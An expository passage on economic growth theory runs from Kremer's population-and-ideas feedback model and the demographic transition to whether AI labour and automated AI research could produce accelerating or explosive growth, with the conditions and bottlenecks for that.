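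Kremer's fuller model, in the third section of the 1993 paper, already had a demographic transition. Population growth rises with income when people are poor and falls with income when they are rich. Population growth therefore has a maximum, and population can no longer keep up with technology once keeping up would require growth above that maximum. If the maximum is 2% a year, roughly the historical peak, Kremer's regression implies that this happens at 3.8 billion people, which the world passed shortly after 1970. Technology may keep accelerating for a while afterwards because of earlier population growth.

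Kremer based the fall in fertility on evidence and on other economists' theories, including the theory that higher wages make the time spent raising children more costly. Charles Jones, in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001), included parents' choice of how many children to have in the model. Higher wages let poor parents afford more children, but at high incomes the rising cost of parents' time outweighs this effect and fertility falls. Jones matched the model to population and income since 25,000 BCE. The feedback between people and ideas was central to the result, and so was a rise in the share of output that went to inventors, which Jones considered arguably the most important factor in the shift to modern growth.

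Oded Galor and David Weil's model, in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000), centers on education. In the model, faster technological change makes schooling more valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate each of them more. A larger population speeds up technological change, which eventually slows population growth and so ends the loop. Roodman considers this perhaps the most comprehensive of these models and says that it can explain the Malthusian era, the industrial revolution and the demographic transition together. All three models were designed to reproduce a known history, so their success shows that the explanation is coherent but is weaker evidence that it is correct.

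### What happens when population stops growing

Semi-endogenous growth models are a family of models in which ideas get harder to find, so that steady growth needs a steadily growing number of researchers. In terms of the equation for technology, φ is below 1. Each advance then lowers the growth rate of technology, and each additional researcher raises it. The rate stays constant only if the two effects cancel, which requires p^ψ to grow as fast as A^(1−φ). If population grows at a constant rate n, and researchers are a constant share of it, technology must therefore grow at the rate that Kremer took from Jones,

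ψn/(1−φ)

Population size does not appear in this formula. A world with twice as many people would have better technology, but in the long run its technology would not improve any faster.

With Kremer's values, the formula has technology growing at twice the rate of population, so if population growth slows to 0.5% a year, technological growth slows to 1%. If population stops growing, technological growth falls slowly, from 2% a year to 1% after 83 years and 0.5% after 250. If population shrinks by 1% a year, total future research is finite, and technology never exceeds about 3.2 times its starting level. Davidson considers this kind of stagnation highly plausible this century because population growth is slowing.

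One objection is that population growth has already slowed a great deal without this effect. Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at a fairly steady rate. The usual answer is that the number of researchers matters, not the number of people. The number of researchers can grow faster than the population while the share of people who do research is rising, but that share cannot rise forever.

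How much of past growth came from the rising share of people in research depends on φ. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) gives an estimate equivalent to a φ of about −2.1 for the United States between 1930 and 2015. With that φ and a ψ of 1, population growth of 1% a year would support technological growth of only about 0.3% a year. Most of the growth in that period would then have come from a shift of people into research, which cannot go on indefinitely, so growth could slow considerably even before population stops growing.

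### One acceleration or a few jumps

Davidson's diagnosis assumes that the ideas feedback loop caused the acceleration. Ben Garfinkel, among others, doubts that history shows one smooth acceleration. In this view, growth jumped a few times, chiefly when people took up farming and again in the industrial revolution, and changes particular to each period, such as new institutions or sources of energy, could explain the jumps. Both sides agree that growth is much faster now than it was in 1700, so the test is whether it was already accelerating before then. Garfinkel also warned that when a growth rate has recently jumped, a hyperbola will often be the simplest curve that fits the data but a poor guide to future growth.

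The ancient data cannot settle this. In the figures that Yakovenko uses, population grew at a roughly constant 0.036% a year from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, even though the population itself multiplied about twelvefold. In Kremer's figures, the growth rate rose fifteenfold over the same period, from 0.0045% a year before 5000 BCE to 0.069% after 4000 BCE. The two series are not independent, since compilers of ancient population figures have largely copied and adjusted one another's estimates. Yakovenko's series also relies on a database that Roodman avoided because much of it seems to be interpolated.

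For later centuries, Yakovenko's results fall between the two readings. Population growth accelerated between 3000 BCE and 1700, but on a curve that would not reach infinity until the year 3130. Around 1700, the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. A much steeper curve fits the data from then until 2000.

Roodman replied to Garfinkel that the important question is whether B is above 0, not whether it is 1. Garfinkel accepted the criticism, since he had mostly tested whether growth was proportional to the size of the economy, which is the case B = 1. Evidence against B = 1 counts against Kremer's simple model, but growth with B at 0.55 also reaches infinity. The 0.55 case is harder to detect because a tenfold increase in the economy's size makes growth only about three and a half times as fast, rather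 than ten times, and errors in the ancient figures could easily hide a change that small.

Roodman also argued that nobody can tell which pattern fits better without first specifying how random errors arise. Roodman's own model specifies this, and it counts in Garfinkel's favour, because the surge in the industrial revolution and the slowdown since 1960 do not look like random departures from a smooth acceleration. Roodman accepted that growth may have come in jumps, but knew of no simple theory that would produce them.

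Even if it did, further acceleration remains possible. Robin Hanson, in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), described history as a series of phases of steady growth, each much faster than the last. Extrapolating from the earlier jumps, Hanson suggested that in the next phase the world economy could double in days or weeks. Garfinkel also thought that two past jumps were reason to take the possibility of another seriously.

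## Whether AI labour can take the place of population

Davidson argued in 2021 that AI could restart the ideas feedback loop, which the demographic transition had broken. If AI systems substitute well enough for people in both production and research, a richer world can again turn output into researchers by building and running more AI systems, whose ideas then raise output. Because the old loop made growth accelerate, Davidson expects the new one to do so by default, possibly until growth is explosive (more than 30% a year in gross world product).

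Davidson judged explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. The survey did not prompt them to think about advanced AI or the acceleration of growth before 1900.

The 2021 argument assumes AI that can already replace people. In a 2023 report, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, Davidson modelled how AI might reach that point. In his model, AI labour depends on computing power and software efficiency, and AI takes over tasks gradually as both improve. AI therefore speeds up research well before it can do all of the work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count the 2023 report among the founding works on the subject.

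### The condition for acceleration

Kremer's equations can show how strong the new loop has to be. Replace the population p with M, a stock of AI labour that includes the machines it runs on, and let a share s of output go into building more of it:

Y = A M^α

yearly increase in M = sY

new ideas per year = g M^ψ A^φ

The exponent α now measures how much output depends on inputs that investment can increase. The remainder, 1 − α, is the share of fixed factors, which include land and any human work that AI cannot do.

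Dividing by M and A gives the two growth rates. AI labour grows at the rate sA M^(α−1), and technology grows at the rate g M^ψ A^(φ−1). Suppose M rises by 1%. For M to keep growing as fast as before, A has to rise by (1 − α)%. Together these changes alter the growth rate of technology by ψ − (1 − α)(1 − φ) percent, so growth accelerates if

ψ > (1 − α)(1 − φ)

This is the condition under which Kremer's exponent is positive. The Malthusian assumption is no longer needed, because output only has to add to the number of researchers.

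AI labour is also free of the limit on population growth that helps end the acceleration in Kremer's fuller model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months.

The table applies the condition to Kremer's values and to the estimate by Bloom and colleagues for the United States, which assumes ψ = 1.

| Values | ψ | 1 − φ | Share of fixed factors | (1 − α)(1 − φ) | Does growth accelerate? |
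|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer | 1.2 | 0.6 | One third | 0.2 | Yes |
| Bloom and colleagues | 1 | 3.1 | One third | 1.03 | No, by a narrow margin |
| Bloom and colleagues | 1 | 3.1 | One tenth | 0.31 | Yes |

With Kremer's values, the loop meets the condition by a wide margin. With those of Bloom and colleagues, it works only if the share of fixed factors is below 1/3.1, or 32%. Kremer's figure of one third was for land, which earns a much smaller share of income in a modern rich economy. But wages are more than half of income in most rich countries, and human work counts as a fixed factor until AI can do it. If people still did work worth half of output, the right-hand side would be 1.55 with the US estimate, and growth would not accelerate.

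The same adjustment applies to research, because ψ here covers only the part of research effort that AI supplies. If people still did all the research, ψ would be zero, and the loop would fail for any φ below 1 as long as some factor was fixed.

At the other extreme, there are no fixed factors, so α is 1 and the right-hand side is zero. Any contribution from AI to research then makes growth accelerate. Even without new ideas, M would grow at the constant rate sA, because machines would build more machines and no fixed factor would slow their growth. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models of this kind and find that automating production alone would have a dramatic effect.

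*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the reasoning to an economy with several research sectors that make one another more productive. Growth becomes explosive if these links and the higher output that funds further research together outweigh diminishing returns. The inequality above is the simplest case, with one research sector and one stock of AI labour. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. The simulation assumes full automation of software research and does not show that it is near.

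### A faster loop inside AI software

The loop through the whole economy needs chip factories, data centres and power stations, which take years to build. A second loop could run inside AI companies on the chips they already have. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes this as a growing population of digital researchers, which keeps doubling if doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms.

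Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the mathematics, starting from Kremer and Jones. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, and let C be a fixed amount of computing power. The amount of AI labour is then CA, and the equation for ideas becomes

new ideas per year = g C^ψ A^(ψ+φ)

Growth accelerates if ψ + φ is above 1, or equivalently if ψ/(1 − φ) is above 1. This is the earlier condition with α set to zero. It is harder to meet for given ψ and φ because doubling A only doubles the number of researchers. In Kremer's model, doubling technology supports eight times as many people.

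The ratio ψ/(1 − φ), called the returns to research, measures how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. The estimate by Bloom and colleagues implies a ratio of 0.32 for the whole US economy, far below the threshold of 1. Estimates for software are higher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists published central estimates from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models, and most of their ranges include values both above and below 1.

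A ratio a little above 1 could have large effects because the digital population might start out large. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs. Such companies now employ thousands. If the returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and no other bottlenecks arose, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

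Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the loop already sustains itself. They measure AI systems on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Raising a model's score by one point requires about a 15% gain in algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so a 15% gain in efficiency requires about 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each one-point improvement in the model makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive after a gain of 16 points, which is about 9% per point, less than the 15% required.

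By this measure the loop is still too weak, and a fourfold gain is probably an overestimate. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point seems to be rising. The 15% threshold is also rough, because outsiders don't know how the companies divide their spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

Even a loop that passes the threshold need not lead to infinite growth. Ord points out that the equations treat feedback as continuous, whereas each generation of AI takes time to build the next. If that time cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, and AI labour stays finite however much each one adds. It can still grow faster than any exponential. For AI labour to become infinite at a finite date (a singularity), the time per generation has to shrink towards zero quickly enough, for example by halving with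 each generation. Ord considers this unlikely and treats faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity as the default.

Faster progress in software also might not reach the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which raise output. AI could become very good at optimising code, where it can test each change quickly, but improve much more slowly at work with few data or no clear measure of success. The software loop would then accelerate without causing Davidson's explosive growth.

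### What could weaken the substitution

Counting AI systems as researchers assumes that enough weak researchers can match a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, taken literally, this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Kremer's model makes the same assumption, but it is less of a problem there because a larger population also contains more exceptional people, whereas making more copies of one AI system does not produce a better one.

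Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do. If the tasks depend on one another, the human ones set a ceiling on total research, however abundant AI labour becomes. With Tadepalli's central value for how easily one task can make up for another, unlimited AI labour would multiply research output by about 6 if half the tasks still required people, and by about 370 if a tenth did. A lasting acceleration requires both more efficient AI, which adds researchers, and more capable AI, which raises the ceiling.

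Tadepalli estimates how quickly the ceiling is rising from measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take people. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that people still do.

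The returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, on a scale where 1 is the threshold. Both exceed 1 in 49% of simulations that vary the inputs over their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The more useful finding is that efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the simulations, so in this model, slow growth of the digital population is a more likely obstacle than the tasks AI cannot do. This conclusion assumes that only a task's length makes it hard for AI.

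Computing power is a separate constraint because researchers need it to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI might improve those predictions, but the evidence does not yet show the limits of this approach.

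Some research also has to happen in sequence, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* emphasises. A training run can take three months or more, and a million researchers waiting for its result are little more useful than a thousand. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient.

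Duplication may be the most serious weakness in the comparison with population. Kremer assumed independent inventors, and his ψ of 1.2 means that they gain more from one another than they lose to duplication. Copies of one model share their training and presumably tend to try the same things. Estimates of the returns to research are based mainly on human researchers. If those returns are 1.2 with a ψ of 1, but ψ is only 0.75 for AI copies, the returns fall to 0.9 and the software loop slows.

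An experiment by METR, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, gives some support to this worry. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on a single problem, so they are weak evidence about research in general.

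A developer can reduce duplication by giving copies different questions and sharing their results at once, which Kremer's scattered inventors could not do. More capable models can also find improvements that earlier models missed, however many copies were searching. The loop then depends on better AI as well as more of it, which departs further from Kremer's model than replacing p with M suggests.

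### How much research AI does now

AI already does a substantial part of the research at leading companies. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. AI's share of the company's approved code had passed 80% by May, up from low single digits in January 2025.

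AI's progress is uneven across tasks. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, yet OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Such tasks help set Tadepalli's ceiling as long as only people can do them. AI completes other research tasks that take people just as long, so a task's length is an imperfect guide to whether AI can do it.

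These reports show that AI labour can replace some research labour, which is the premise of Davidson's argument. They do not measure ψ, which depends on how much research speeds up when the number of AI researchers doubles.

### Scarce chips and Boserup's pressure

In all these models, AI contributes to innovation through its numbers or its ability. None includes an equation in which scarcity makes anyone look harder for better methods, as population pressure does in Boserup's theory. Tadepalli's model does include scarcity. When AI becomes able to do more tasks while computing power stays fixed, each task gets less computing power, much as each family gets less land when a village grows. But this scarcity only limits research output and does not prompt a search for better methods.

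The closest parallel is in an appendix by Cunningham and colleagues. Past improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones, so software progress might stall if computing power stopped growing. But developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected more chips every year. A lasting shortage would give them reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that scarcity and prices influence which kinds of improvement people look for.

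A developer in this position would resemble a village that shortens its fallow, since both try to get more from a resource they cannot expand. The resemblance is only partial, because Boserup's farmers mostly adopted methods they already knew and worked longer hours to use them, whereas the developer would have to invent new methods. A shortage of chips would also reduce the number of AI researchers available to invent them, while a shortage of land in Boserup's account comes from having more people. Cunningham and colleagues leave directed technical change out of their formal models and list it as future work.
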